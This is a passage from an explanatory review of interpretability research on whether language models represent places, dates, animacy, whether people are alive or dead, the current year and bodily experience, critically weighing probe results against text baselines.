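| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

For world places the calculation is

(0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.301 / 0.39 ≈ 0.77

Letter strings account for 61% of the variation in where places are, and the probe recovers about three quarters of the rest. That is much less impressive than 0.911 looks, but it is still a lot of information that the model must have learned in training.

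For New York City, by contrast, probing the models does no better than counting letters. The 70B model's score is within the margin of error of the letter-counting floor (0.29 to 0.37), and the 7B model's score of 0.219 is below it. Names of schools, bridges and housing projects often contain a borough or a number, which is enough for letter counting to do this well. Gurnee and Tegmark had taken the larger model's better result as a hint that big enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that the result is equally consistent with larger models making better use of borough names. When the original probes had to place a borough missing from their training data, their proximity error was 0.433, not far from chance.

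People have addresses at this scale. Current models may well do better on city streets than Llama-2, which dates from 2023, but neither study tested them.

For historical figures, the spelling of a name alone predicts surprisingly well when the person lived. Names go in and out of fashion, and "Blanche of Castile" looks medieval even to a reader who has never heard of her. The 70B model achieves 0.58 of the possible improvement over this spelling baseline and the 7B model achieves 0.46, so both add some information beyond the spelling.

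### The right century, roughly

The other text baseline, less crude than spelling, uses word associations. Barenholtz replaced the activations with static word vectors, averaged over the words in each name, and reran the analysis on the world places and the historical figures. Depending on the set of vectors, the probes reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 on coordinates and 0.42–0.57 on year of death. For the dates, word associations did no better than letter counts. Probes on Llama-2-7B's activations scored clearly higher in the same reanalysis, with 0.87 on coordinates and 0.78 on year of death.

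Some of its lead might come from merely combining the tokens of a name, because the probe uses only the last one. Barenholtz tested this by averaging the model's input vectors over all the tokens of a name, before any layer had processed them. The scores were 0.52–0.60, about the same as for static vectors, so the layers must do more than combine the tokens.

Language models might settle whom or what a name refers to. An average of the vectors for "Carl" and "Sagan" mixes the astronomer with every other Carl in the corpus. To avoid this problem, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. It computes each vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles connected to it. Sagan's vector therefore summarizes text that mentions the astronomer himself.

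| Representation | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error | Year of death, R² | Year of death, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, identified entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

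For year of death, the R² values of the fixed entity vectors and Llama-2-7B are within statistical error of each other. For places, Llama-2-7B's R² is about 0.11 higher, and its typical error is less than a third of the fixed vectors' error.

The entity vectors have some unfair advantages over a language model. Each one has already been matched to the right person, whereas a language model has to identify the person from a name. The vectors and the datasets also both come from Wikipedia. The vectors exist for only 63% of the historical figures, and those figures are easier to date by any method. Barenholtz offers them only as an existence proof that, once you know who someone is, a record of the words found around that person is enough to date their death about as well as Llama-2-7B does.

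To judge how accurately the probes date people, Barenholtz compares them with an *oracle*, a predictor that receives each person's true century of death and outputs the average year for that century. The oracle's R² rounds to 1.00, even though it has no other information about anyone.

This happens because the timeline is so long. The deaths span nearly 2,800 years, with a standard deviation of roughly 450 years, while deaths spread evenly across a single century have a standard deviation of about 29 years. Differences within centuries therefore account for about (29/450)² ≈ 0.004 of the total variance, and a predictor that dated every death to the exact day could beat the oracle by at most that much.

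R² on this dataset thus barely reflects whether a model can tell which of two Victorians died first. To measure that, Barenholtz subtracted the century averages from the predictions and from the true dates, then correlated what remained. The correlation *r* would be 1 if the predictions tracked the true dates perfectly within centuries, and 0 if they didn't track them at all. Llama-2-7B scored 0.12, Pythia-2.8B 0.10 and GloVe 0.05, so none of them puts people from the same century in a meaningful order.

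The models don't reliably place people in the right century either. Half of Llama-2-7B's predictions for the held-out figures are wrong by more than 95 years. An error of that size could move Jane Austen's death from 1817 to 1912.

A defender of the timeline could reply that the probe missed the order within centuries because, by the arithmetic above, getting it right would barely have improved the probe's fit. A further experiment by Barenholtz partly tests this. It removes from the activations everything that a linear map can predict from the century, then trains a new probe on the remainder, so that only the order within centuries is left to learn. For people, *r* was 0.13.

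The same procedure gave a different result for places. Llama-2-7B's original probe was weak at ordering places within a country (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude), but the fresh probe reached 0.55 and 0.53. When Barenholtz also removed whatever static word vectors could predict, the figures for places were still 0.46 and 0.39, while the figure for people fell to 0.03. These results suggest that the model does more than sort places into countries. Llama-2-7B appears to represent roughly where places are within a country, but for people it appears to represent little more than their era.

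A last check on the same data withheld each continent in turn from training, instead of single countries or centuries. Every method then predicted coordinates less accurately than always guessing the average would have. Without the Americas in its training data, the probe on Llama-2-7B missed their longitudes by a median of about 150 degrees, nearly the opposite side of the globe. These errors may come partly from the probe, which can't learn to convert coordinates for a region it wasn't trained on.

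When Barenholtz withheld each fifth of the timeline in turn, R² fell to 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B. Both sets of averaged word vectors and the entity vectors scored below zero. The language models' margin is modest, but it is the best sign in the reanalysis that they encode something about when people lived that fixed associations do not.

### Why text has the shape of a map

It may seem odd that a record of which words occur together should contain a map at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical explanation. They start from the observation that how often two words for times or places occur together depends mainly on the distance between them:

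P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) · P(*j*) · C(distance between *i* and *j*)

P(*i*) and P(*j*) are the frequencies of the two words, P(*i*, *j*) is how often they appear in the same stretch of text, and C is a function that decreases as the distance grows. "1914" appears near "1918" more often than near "1750", and a pair such as "1814" and "1818" should follow much the same pattern. This property is called translation symmetry, because moving both words along the timeline by the same amount leaves C unchanged.

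Static word vectors are approximately a compressed version of the table of these co-occurrences. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the table has the symmetry, the compressed vectors vary in waves. The vectors for years differ most along the slowest wave, which runs roughly from low at the start of the period to high at the end and so gives a crude timeline. Each faster wave adds finer detail, and a linear probe can add the waves together to estimate the date, with less error as it includes more of them. The same thing happens for places in two dimensions.

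The predicted shapes matched those Karkada and colleagues found for calendar months, historical years and American states, both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside language models. The vectors for the months still formed a circle in the correct order after the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the table. The associations between each month and seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" are enough to recover the circle.

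They did not test names of people, but the account extends naturally to them, since contemporaries share wars, rulers and titles. Barenholtz illustrates this account for places by listing the ordinary words whose vectors are most similar to the names of places in each direction. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to the American universities "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "dengue". Some of these words correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of them is a coordinate.

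The theory shows that a map can appear in a system that only compresses word counts. Such a map can still be a real one, because the counts reflect how the world is arranged. Leeds and Bradford appear together in texts largely because the two cities are next to each other. A system that compresses enough text will recover part of the arrangement that produced it.

Researchers still disagree about what kind of structure the model has. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that a model locates a place by combining its nearest reference points at several levels of detail, and that larger models have more reference points and more levels. If they are right, sorting places into countries is the coarse stage of a real map, and Llama-2-7B's partial success within countries is the expected next stage. Barenholtz thinks richer word associations could produce the same improvement, and claims only that decoding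 scores cannot settle whether language models have internal models of the world.

One way to separate the two is to check whether the structure extends beyond the examples that define it, as a calendar does. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) tried this using embeddings, the single list of numbers that a commercial model returns for a whole text, without looking inside a model. They averaged a few early texts and a few late ones, used the difference as a time axis, and ranked the remaining texts by their position along it.

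This worked well for State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. With one company's embeddings, the method's ranking of the speeches by Republican presidents agreed with the true order at a Kendall's τ of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The same method reliably ordered days of newspaper coverage from 2020 to 2025 only when the days fell between the early and late examples. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects how topics and events changed in that period, not an abstract dimension of time.

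Their results for places were similar. Positions along an east–west axis correlated at 0.94 with true longitude, but the Statue of Liberty was placed far from New York. They suggest that its many replicas or the ordinary words "statue" and "liberty" may be responsible. Either explanation points to an embedding shaped by the text around a name. None of their tests involves people, and the embeddings a company returns through its interface may differ from a chatbot's internal activations. Still, the failure beyond the examples is what one would expect if the information about dates comes from vocabulary.

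### Does the model use its dates?

To find out whether the models use what the probes can read, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights line up with the direction a probe had learned. They found several whose activity follows latitude, longitude or date fairly closely, across several kinds of names. No one had trained these neurons on coordinates, so they are better evidence than the probes that the model itself organises information by space and time.

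They then intervened on a few of these neurons in Llama-2-7B. The activation of one neuron in layer 19 had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a prompt saying that a famous work "was written in 19" and held the neuron at a series of fixed values. This changed the model's prediction for the next digit, and so for the decade, for the song, the film and the book they tried.

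Switching neurons off entirely had more ambiguous effects. Removing one space neuron hurt the model's predictions most in sentences about the Köppen climate classification system. Removing another hurt them most just before the word "Europe", as in a sentence about Mount Etna. The time neurons mattered most in sentences about pop singles and albums. These neurons might contribute to a map or a timeline, but they might only help the model predict text in climate articles and discographies. None of these experiments involved the historical figures.

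Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on the map more directly. In *More than Correlation*, they altered the spatial representations in two earlier models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, which affected both next-word prediction and a task that depends on geography. A philosophical paper, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers moved the activation for a city such as Tokyo towards or away from the position the probe associates with its true coordinates. Moving it away made the models much worse at completing sentences like "Tokyo is located in the country of".

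That is good evidence that the model uses this information. But the correct answer is a country, so a model that only grouped places by country would also fail if someone moved Tokyo out of its group. Asking about two towns in the same country, such as which is further north, would be a better test.

For people, the best evidence comes from Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. Llama 2 correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. When they shifted the activations for a person along a direction associated with birth year, the year the model gave became earlier or later, depending on the sign and strength of the shift. By the third of the four tests for representing a person, the model uses birth year information that can be decoded from its activations.

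The direction may only track the difference between the vocabulary of one era and that of another. If so, pushing Popper towards the nineteenth century would make an earlier year more likely even in a model with no notion of a lifespan. It would count against this explanation if the model's answers to related questions changed consistently too. For example, a model that now puts Popper's birth in 1802 should also change his age in 1850 and allow that he might have met Charles Darwin. A stated year alone can't show whether the model has changed how it represents Popper's life or only the date it attaches to his name.

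There is also a trap in going from a probe to an intervention. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses birth years in Llama-2-7B as a test case because researchers already know that a usable direction exists there. If a probe predicts the year well but pushing along its direction fails to change the answer, the fault must lie with the probe. The test gives the model 8,000 prompts of the form "X was born in 19", all about people born between 1900 and 1999, and calculates the average decade that the model expects:

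E[*d*] = Σ *d* · P(*d*)

where *d* runs over the ten possible next digits and P(*d*) is the probability that the model gives to each. The paper argues that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights favour directions that predict the year without controlling it. Gurnee and Tegmark did use such a penalty, but that alone doesn't guarantee that their probe's direction for year of death is one the model relies on.

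These prompts stay inside a single century, the range in which Barenholtz's probes could barely put people in order. The two results are compatible because a direction can move the stated decade up and down even if people are not in the correct order along it. A model may also hold little more than an era at the name itself, and retrieve the exact year through later attention heads only when a question calls for it. That would explain how Llama 2 can give Popper's exact birth year while a probe on the last token of a name can be off by most of a century. No one seems to have tested this explanation on the historical figures.

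### Where someone is now

Even a perfectly predicted date of birth or death is a fact about a famous person that training text repeats. Ruth's location, by contrast, comes from one sentence, may not apply to her sibling, and changes when the ambulance leaves for the hospital. No published study appears to have trained a probe to predict where a particular person lives or currently is.

The closest work is about objects rather than people. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts in which operations change the contents of numbered boxes, and trains probes to recover which objects are in which box. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes on the final token could not reliably recover the overall state of the boxes at any layer. The model may leave the information spread across the earlier sentences and combine it only when it has to produce an answer.

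If models treat people in the same way, a probe might not be able to read from any single activation after "the paramedics have taken her to St James's" that Ruth is now in hospital, even if the model would correctly answer a question about where she is. Testing this would require texts that always mention both the flat and the hospital and vary only which one she is in, since otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting the name of the place.

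## Do models tell living beings from things, and the living from the dead?

Ruth's sibling never says that Ruth is alive, but a human reader assumes it, since Ruth is talking and an ambulance would otherwise be pointless. The reader assumes both that Ruth is the kind of thing that can be alive, unlike her flat or the tablets, and that she hasn't died. Linguists and psychologists have studied the distinction between living beings and things, called animacy, for decades. Interpretability researchers have paid less attention to the distinction between the living and the dead, and have mostly tested it on famous people.

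### Objects that come alive in a story

English rarely marks a noun as animate or inanimate, but the words around the noun reflect the distinction, because only an animate thing can walk or think. A network can therefore learn a good deal about animacy from text alone. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained a simple network on sentences from an artificial language, and its representations of animate and inanimate nouns formed separate clusters. Since even a simple network forms such clusters, finding them in a large model doesn't show much.

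Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, first gave GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models pairs of sentences such as "Lisa was kissed by the boys" and "Lisa was kissed by the blouses". The models usually gave the sensible sentence a higher probability. They did as well as human judges on active sentences, but scored about 80% on passive ones, where people scored 86%. The paper notes that a model could do this by associating "kissed" with "boys" and not with "blouses", without representing anything as alive.

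So they turned to stories in which an object behaves like a person, taken from a 2006 Dutch experiment by Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum. The experiment recorded people's N400, an electrical brain response that is larger when a word doesn't fit what came before. In one story, a girl sits next to a diamond who tells her that he likes eating erasers and singing songs. The story then calls the diamond either "foolish" or "valuable". The N400 was much smaller for "foolish", although real diamonds are never foolish and often valuable.

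Hanna and colleagues measured the models' *surprisal*, which is −log₂ of the probability a model gives to a word. Without the story, "valuable" had lower surprisal than "foolish". After the story, the order reversed for every model, and the larger models gave lower surprisal to the adjective that suited a living character in over 90% of the 60 stories.

In another set of stories, a nurse consoles either a sailor or an oar after a boating accident. At first mention, the oar produced a larger N400 in people and higher surprisal in models than the sailor did. By the third sentence, people's N400 no longer differed between the two, but surprisal was still slightly higher for the oar in most of the models. Only the largest had fully adapted. This experiment is weaker evidence than the one with the diamond because language models are good at copying words that have just appeared, as "oar" had.

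In the diamond story, the sentences before the adjective mention strange behaviour and eating erasers, and such words make "foolish" more likely whoever or whatever they describe. Removing the whole story removes those words too, so the comparison shows that context matters but not that the model has classed this diamond as a living thing. A better control would keep the vocabulary but have the girl sing and eat the erasers while the diamond stays on her finger.

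### The search for an animacy circuit

The 2023 experiments measured only outputs. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible. They used four open models: GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

Their test sentences stop just before a noun. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, such as a detective, and "The victim was blinded by the" calls for something like a flash or a storm. The two differ only in the verb. GPT-5.4 proposed the words, the researchers checked them by hand, and another model filtered out implausible combinations. The researchers also removed words that some of the models split into several tokens, which left 9,532 pairs.

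No single noun is the right answer, so Punzo and colleagues compared two lists of 400 to 450 nouns each. For any unfinished sentence,

score = average logit of the person nouns − average logit of the thing nouns

where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. A model gets a pair right if the score is positive after "examined" and negative after "blinded". Guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, and the four models succeeded on 45% to 50%. That is well above chance, but it also means that each model failed on at least half the pairs. A model that leans towards people whatever the verb will fail this test even if the verb shifts its preference in the right direction.

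The search for a circuit used only pairs that the model got right, 500 per model. An approximate form of patching ranked all the connections between the model's components by how much they seemed to matter. The researchers then ran the "blinded" sentence, fed in the activations from the "examined" sentence through the top-ranked connections only, and measured how much of the preference for persons came back:

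faithfulness = (patched score − "blinded" score) / ("examined" score − "blinded" score)

A value of 1 means that the selected connections restore the whole difference. Reaching 0.85 took 1.7% of the connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Random sets of the same size restored almost nothing. Circuits for narrower tasks, such as recalling a country's capital, are smaller.

They also tested whether the models needed these connections. Disrupting only the 20 highest-ranked ones cut faithfulness to below 0.06 in every model. The most damaging alternative set of 20 left faithfulness at 0.58 in Qwen and about 0.7 in the others. When the researchers removed the whole circuit and repeated the search, they found no substitute.

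It is less clear what those 20 connections do. Many of them involve the first MLP block, which processes the verb, and attention heads that appear to pass information about the verb to "by" and then to "the". Cutting such a route would stop any information about the verb from reaching the end of the sentence, whether or not it concerned animacy. Punzo and colleagues think the first block prepares or routes information, which later MLP blocks turn into a preference for one kind of noun.

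They also found that verbs like "examined" and verbs like "blinded" already form separate groups in the activations entering the first layer. At that point the model has only looked up the token's embedding, so the difference comes from the verb itself, not from anything the model has worked out about the scene. A text baseline that used only the verb would probably do well on this task. The circuit covers the later step, where the model turns the verb into expectations about hundreds of nouns.

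### Where the circuit stops working

A circuit for animacy in general should work on other sentences and nouns. Punzo and colleagues tested it on passive sentences from the same collection Hanna and colleagues had used, on sentences with names of people and non-human things (places, organisations, products) in place of ordinary nouns, and on passive sentences containing such names. The table shows how often the circuit alone gave the right preference.

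| Model | New sentences | Names instead of nouns | Both changes | Whole model, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95% | 69% | 5% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% | 94% |

With both changes, the whole models still did well but the circuits mostly failed, so the models must handle part of the task with components outside the circuit. The successes in the first column were also easier to achieve than they look, because the right answer in the borrowed sentences, such as "Amanda was respected by some", is always a person. A circuit that always chose a person would get every one of them right without using the verb.

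A search run directly on the names found circuits that shared many connections with the original ones, so the two tasks seem to use partly the same mechanisms. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found one circuit for animacy-sensitive behaviour, not the only one.

Even the term "animacy" is too broad here. Every noun on the animate list was a word for a person, such as "officer", "farmer" or "detective", while the other list held artefacts, substances, events and the like. Neither list included dogs, oaks or bacteria, though all are alive. The verbs divide deliberate acts from things that physical forces do. The circuit may track whether a sentence needs someone acting on purpose, which is the contrast the researchers say they tested. That contrast is very different from the one between living and nonliving things, and so are the animacy scales that linguists use. One scale cited by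 Punzo and colleagues puts humans at the top, then imaginary beings, animals, plants and bacteria, and finally inanimate things.

The experiment also cannot show how the model represents the victim. She is the same living person in both versions of the sentence, and only the cause of what happens to her changes. Patching between the versions exposes only what differs between them, and the search concerns only the animacy of the noun that comes next. In the overdose message, that noun would be a doctor or a drug, and Ruth would be the victim.

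### Dead or alive

Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, trained linear probes to tell 1,000 dead people from 1,000 living ones. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt like "Tell me something about Marie Curie" and took the activation at the last token. Accuracy was close to 100% on people left out of the training data. When the prompt was "You are Marie Curie", accuracy levelled off at about 85%. Google's Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern with a smaller gap.

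The probe's near-perfect accuracy may be evidence that the model marks people as dead or alive, but the strength of that evidence depends on who the 2,000 people were. Bai and colleagues don't describe the living group or say how they chose it, and they report no text baseline. If the living people were mostly young entertainers and the dead mostly statesmen, a probe could succeed by detecting a person's generation or profession.

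For a later experiment, the paper kept only people who had died long enough before the end of the models' training data, and only 233 of the 1,000 dead people qualified. Taken literally, this rule would exclude anyone who died after about 1963, so most of the dead probably died fairly recently. That makes the probe's task harder than if they were mostly historical figures. But people who died in 1995 were, on average, born earlier than people alive today, and the spelling of a name is a clue to its era. Encyclopaedias also describe the dead in the past tense and the living in the present. A static vector for each name might therefore come close to the probe's score.

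A score near 100% is still interesting, because letter counts are unlikely to produce it. Llama also answered correctly every time when Bai and colleagues asked it directly whether a person was dead or alive, so it has the information. We don't yet know whether it stores a person's death as an event that ended a life or as one more label attached to the name.

### Probes near the year of death

To test whether the model represents when a person died, Bai and colleagues put a year into the prompt, as in "Tell me something about Marie Curie in 1924". They trained a separate probe for each distance from the year of death, from 1 to 30 years. The 10-year probe, for example, had to label the year 10 years before the death "alive" and the year 10 years after it "dead". The probes were least accurate close to the year of death, both in ordinary prompts and in role play. Bai and colleagues conclude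 that the model has no precise representation of when a person died.

The wording of the prompts could produce the same curve. Suppose the deaths are spread evenly over *W* years, and a predictor ignores the name and calls everyone dead if the year in the prompt falls in the later half of the range. With the prompts set *i* years before and after each death, its accuracy is

accuracy = ½ + *i* / *W*

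(as long as *i* is no more than half of *W*). If *W* is 70, the predictor is right 93% of the time at a distance of 30 years and 51% at a distance of one year, although it uses no information about any individual. Bai and colleagues don't report how the 233 deaths were spread, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. The 100 figures in their role-play tests all died between 1890 and 1993, which suggests that the problem could be serious. Each of these probes also had only 466 examples, a fifth of them used for testing.

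If the probes were relying on the year in this way, their good scores far from the death are weak evidence, and their bad scores close to it are more informative. One year from the death, the year is almost no help, and the probe fails. It would need a comparison between the date in the prompt and the date of death. The model either hasn't made that comparison by the last token or hasn't stored the result in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

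Llama still gave the correct year of death about 91% of the time when asked. As with the historical figures, the date may become available only when a question calls for it. If so, the probes were applied where the model had no reason to compare the dates, since "Tell me something about" someone in a given year doesn't ask whether that person was alive.

### Playing the dead

Bai and colleagues also told models to play people who had died and asked them about American presidents, including some who took office after the person's death. A model playing Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, should not be able to say who was president in 1985. The researchers tested 100 characters on Llama, Gemma, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano.

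On questions about the time after the character's death, Llama declined to answer 18.7% of the time and Claude 9.6%. Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano almost never declined. Even when the models declined, they often gave an answer too. Llama, playing Marie Curie, said she didn't know who the 46th president was, then asked her husband Pierre, who died in 1906, and he told her it was Joe Biden. The refusal rates of Llama and Claude rose gradually over the decades around the character's death, with no jump in the year of death.

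A low refusal rate does not by itself show that a model fails to represent death. A user who wants to chat with Monroe about current politics may prefer an answer, as Bai and colleagues accept. Either always answering or always declining would be a reasonable policy, but Llama mixed the two. It also seems to have been capable of a consistent policy. When the researchers gave the character's year of death and told the model to compare it with the date of the event, refusals to answer about events after the death rose by 75.5 percentage points for Llama and 66.1 for Gemma, though the answers the models still gave were less accurate.

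These models can work out that a dead person would not know something, but they mostly don't do so unless told to. This is a poor result by Yetman's standard of robust behaviour, because the character's death often affects only the answer to "Are you dead or alive?" The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Role play seems to disrupt more than the model's handling of the character's death. When Llama was in character, its accuracy on whether an artwork came out in a given year fell from 85% to 39%, and its accuracy on questions about presidents fell even when the character was a living celebrity such as Taylor Swift. Bai and colleagues interpret the dead-or-alive probe's weaker performance in role play as a sign that the model treats death as less important there. The weaker performance could also be part of this wider disruption. Or the prompts may explain it, since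 a request to "tell me something" about a person calls for biographical information, and "You are Marie Curie" doesn't.

### "Alive" depends on today's date

Curie's death in 1934 is permanent, but someone who was alive when a model's training data ended may have died by the time anyone uses the model, months or years later. To determine whether a person is alive now, the model has to combine information about the person's life with an estimate of the current date.

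van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, examined the second requirement in two ways. One was to ask. The other used grammar. They gave models the words "In 1960 there", or the same with another year, and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past form ("was", "were") or a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The first year for which the past loses is the model's implied current year.

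Across 13 models that had not yet been trained as assistants, the implied year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The models tracked at this stage gave vague answers when asked for the year directly. One small model, OLMo2-1B, gave an average of 2011 over ten phrasings of the question, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After training on example conversations, it always answered 2023, the most common year in those conversations.

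The two kinds of current year rely on different parts of the network. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction that controls the tense, present from layer 4 to layer 22 at the last token of the year. Replacing its value with the value from a different year reliably changed the predicted verb. In the early layers, the swap also worked with four-digit numbers that weren't dates, so the direction may partly encode the kind of number. They found no stable mechanism for the direct question. The tokens and layers that mattered changed with the phrasing, and sometimes the most influential token had nothing to do with time.

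The split matters in practice because developers commonly tell a chatbot the date in its *system prompt*, a block of instructions placed before the conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a version of OLMo2-1B with such a prompt and then gave it 351 different current years between 1900 and 2250. The model repeated the right year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses shifted correctly only 1.7% of the time and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Among eleven other models from three families, the best shifted its tenses correctly for 53% of the years and the rest for no more than 40%.

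The grammatical year seems to come almost directly from the statistics of the training data. The researchers counted how often phrases like "In 2019 there was" occur there, and the counts implied roughly the same current year as the model did.

They did not test sentences about people, but their result suggests a problem for judging who is alive. Writers use the present tense for the living, so a model could judge whether someone is alive by the tense its training texts use for them. That judgment would be fixed when training ended, and telling the model a later date would not change it. But a model that represented lifespans, if told that it is now 2040, should become much less sure that someone born in 1930 is alive, and slightly less sure about someone born in 1990. This experiment would be easy to run, and it would control for wording well, since only the date changes.

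### Asking first whether the person has died

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, came across the same issue in a competition. Teams had to extract facts from an open model without search or further training, and one task was to name the city where a person died. About 40% of the people were still alive, and for them the correct answer was to name no city.

Their system used the version of Google's Gemma 3 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. It generated 128 answers for each person and kept a city if at least 40% of the answers named it. The prompt told the model to write "none" for anyone alive on 1 July 2026. The model still sometimes named the same city repeatedly for a living person, so voting could not remove the error.

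Khalil and Mourad therefore added a separate question. They showed the model ten completed examples of the form "As of 1 July 2026, X is alive" or "is dead", five of each, and had it complete the sentence for the new person 16 times. If it wrote "alive" every time, the system gave no city. This raised the score on the death task by 0.030, on a scale from 0 to 1. The official test had 100 people, so the gain is about three people. The final score on the task was 0.57.

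Khalil and Mourad attribute this to texts mentioning whether someone is alive far more often than where someone died, which makes the first fact easier to recall. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the model would confidently name a place of death for someone it describes as living when asked. It probably retrieves whichever city its training texts associate with the name, perhaps the one where the person lives, without first checking whether the person has died. This is a guess, since Khalil and Mourad did not analyse the wrong cities or look inside the model. The date in the prompt could not have helped much with recent deaths, because Gemma 3 came out in 2025 and its training data contain nothing about who died in the year before July 2026.

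## What do models know about bodies and physical events?

A doctor who has never met Ruth knows from general knowledge of human beings that she has one liver, that it breaks down paracetamol, and that she can't go a month without sleep. To represent Ruth's own body, a model must also represent that her liver has been breaking down this dose since some time this morning. A model could have all of the general knowledge, and pass an exam on overdoses, yet have nothing in its activations that stands for her endangered liver while it processes the message. The reverse is hard to imagine, because a model with no information about what livers do could hardly represent what is happening to hers.

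Researchers have studied general knowledge far more than particular knowledge. Their *behavioural* results come from a model's output, such as its answers or the probabilities it gives to sentences, while their *internal* results come from its activations. A good behavioural result shows that a model has the information in some form, which might be anything from a memorised phrase to a detailed representation.

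### How much do you experience this with your hand?

Psychologists measure the bodily side of a word's meaning by asking people to rate it. For one widely used collection, the Lancaster norms, about 3,500 English speakers rated some 37,000 words from 0 to 5 on how much they experience what each word names through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and *interoception* (sensing the inside of one's own body). They also rated how much they experience it by moving the hand or arm, the foot or leg, the mouth, the rest of the head, and the torso.

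A word's hand rating is the average opinion of how much people use their hands when dealing with the thing it names. "Scissors" presumably has a high rating, but that rating includes no information about how a hand works or how scissors can injure it.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words using the same instructions that people had received. The models used the eleven Lancaster scales and seven scales from the Glasgow norms, which cover qualities such as how pleasant, large or easy to imagine a thing is. Each model rated everything four times. Xu and colleagues averaged the four rounds and calculated Spearman's correlation with the human averages. The correlation is 1 if the model and the people put the words in exactly the same order.

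| Scales | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median of 7) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median of 11) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

On how good or bad a thing is, both models scored above 0.90. On the senses and the limbs, agreement fell sharply.

Part of the fall could be noise in the human ratings. People may not agree about how much they experience freedom with their torsos, and then no model could match them closely. To check, Xu and colleagues compared individual raters with one another and with single runs of each model. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another on touch, taste, sight, interoception and the hand or arm. It agreed with them less well on hearing, smell and the other four parts of the body, so noise doesn't account for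 the whole gap.

The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), reaches the same conclusion and also covers models from Google. According to a summary by Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the models agreed with people most on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory features and least on movement. All of these models are several generations old.

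The Lancaster norms have been public since 2020, so the models' training data may have included some of the answers. That would have raised agreement, but agreement is lowest on these scales, so memorisation can't explain much of the agreement.

These are behavioural results about single words, and a model could match the ratings perfectly without representing anyone's body. For example, hardly anyone can feel their liver, so a model that rated "liver" near zero for every sense would probably agree with most people, but that agreement would be useless to Ruth.

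### Do models register language about the senses?

Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *The Zero Body Problem*, looked for the same kind of information in activations. They ran 272,600 short stories by human writers through five fairly small models: BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They trained linear probes to predict how strongly each story draws on each sense and body part, using the Lancaster scales plus one for how concrete a word is. The best probes reached an R² of about 0.85 for concreteness and between 0.3 and 0.6 for most scales, but no more than 0.17 for the torso.

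The trouble is where the scores came from. Nobody read the stories and judged them. Hicke and colleagues computed each story's score from the rating lists:

score = (1/*n*) · Σ rating(word) · rarity(word)

Here *n* is the number of words in the story that appear on the lists, and the rarity weight, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of common words. A short program can compute the score exactly from the lists and the story. The text baseline is therefore perfect, and predicting this score with a probe cannot show that the model represents anything beyond the story's wording. A probe with an R² of 0.5 shows that some information about a story's vocabulary survives when hundreds of words are compressed into a single vector.

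The scores also reflect oddities in the word lists. For example, Hicke and colleagues give "The capacity to love others richly begins" as a highly interoceptive sentence, though it describes no bodily sensation. The same scales were easy or hard for all five models, despite their different designs, with a correlation of about 0.98 between any two models. This is most likely because the difficulty comes from the stories and the word lists.

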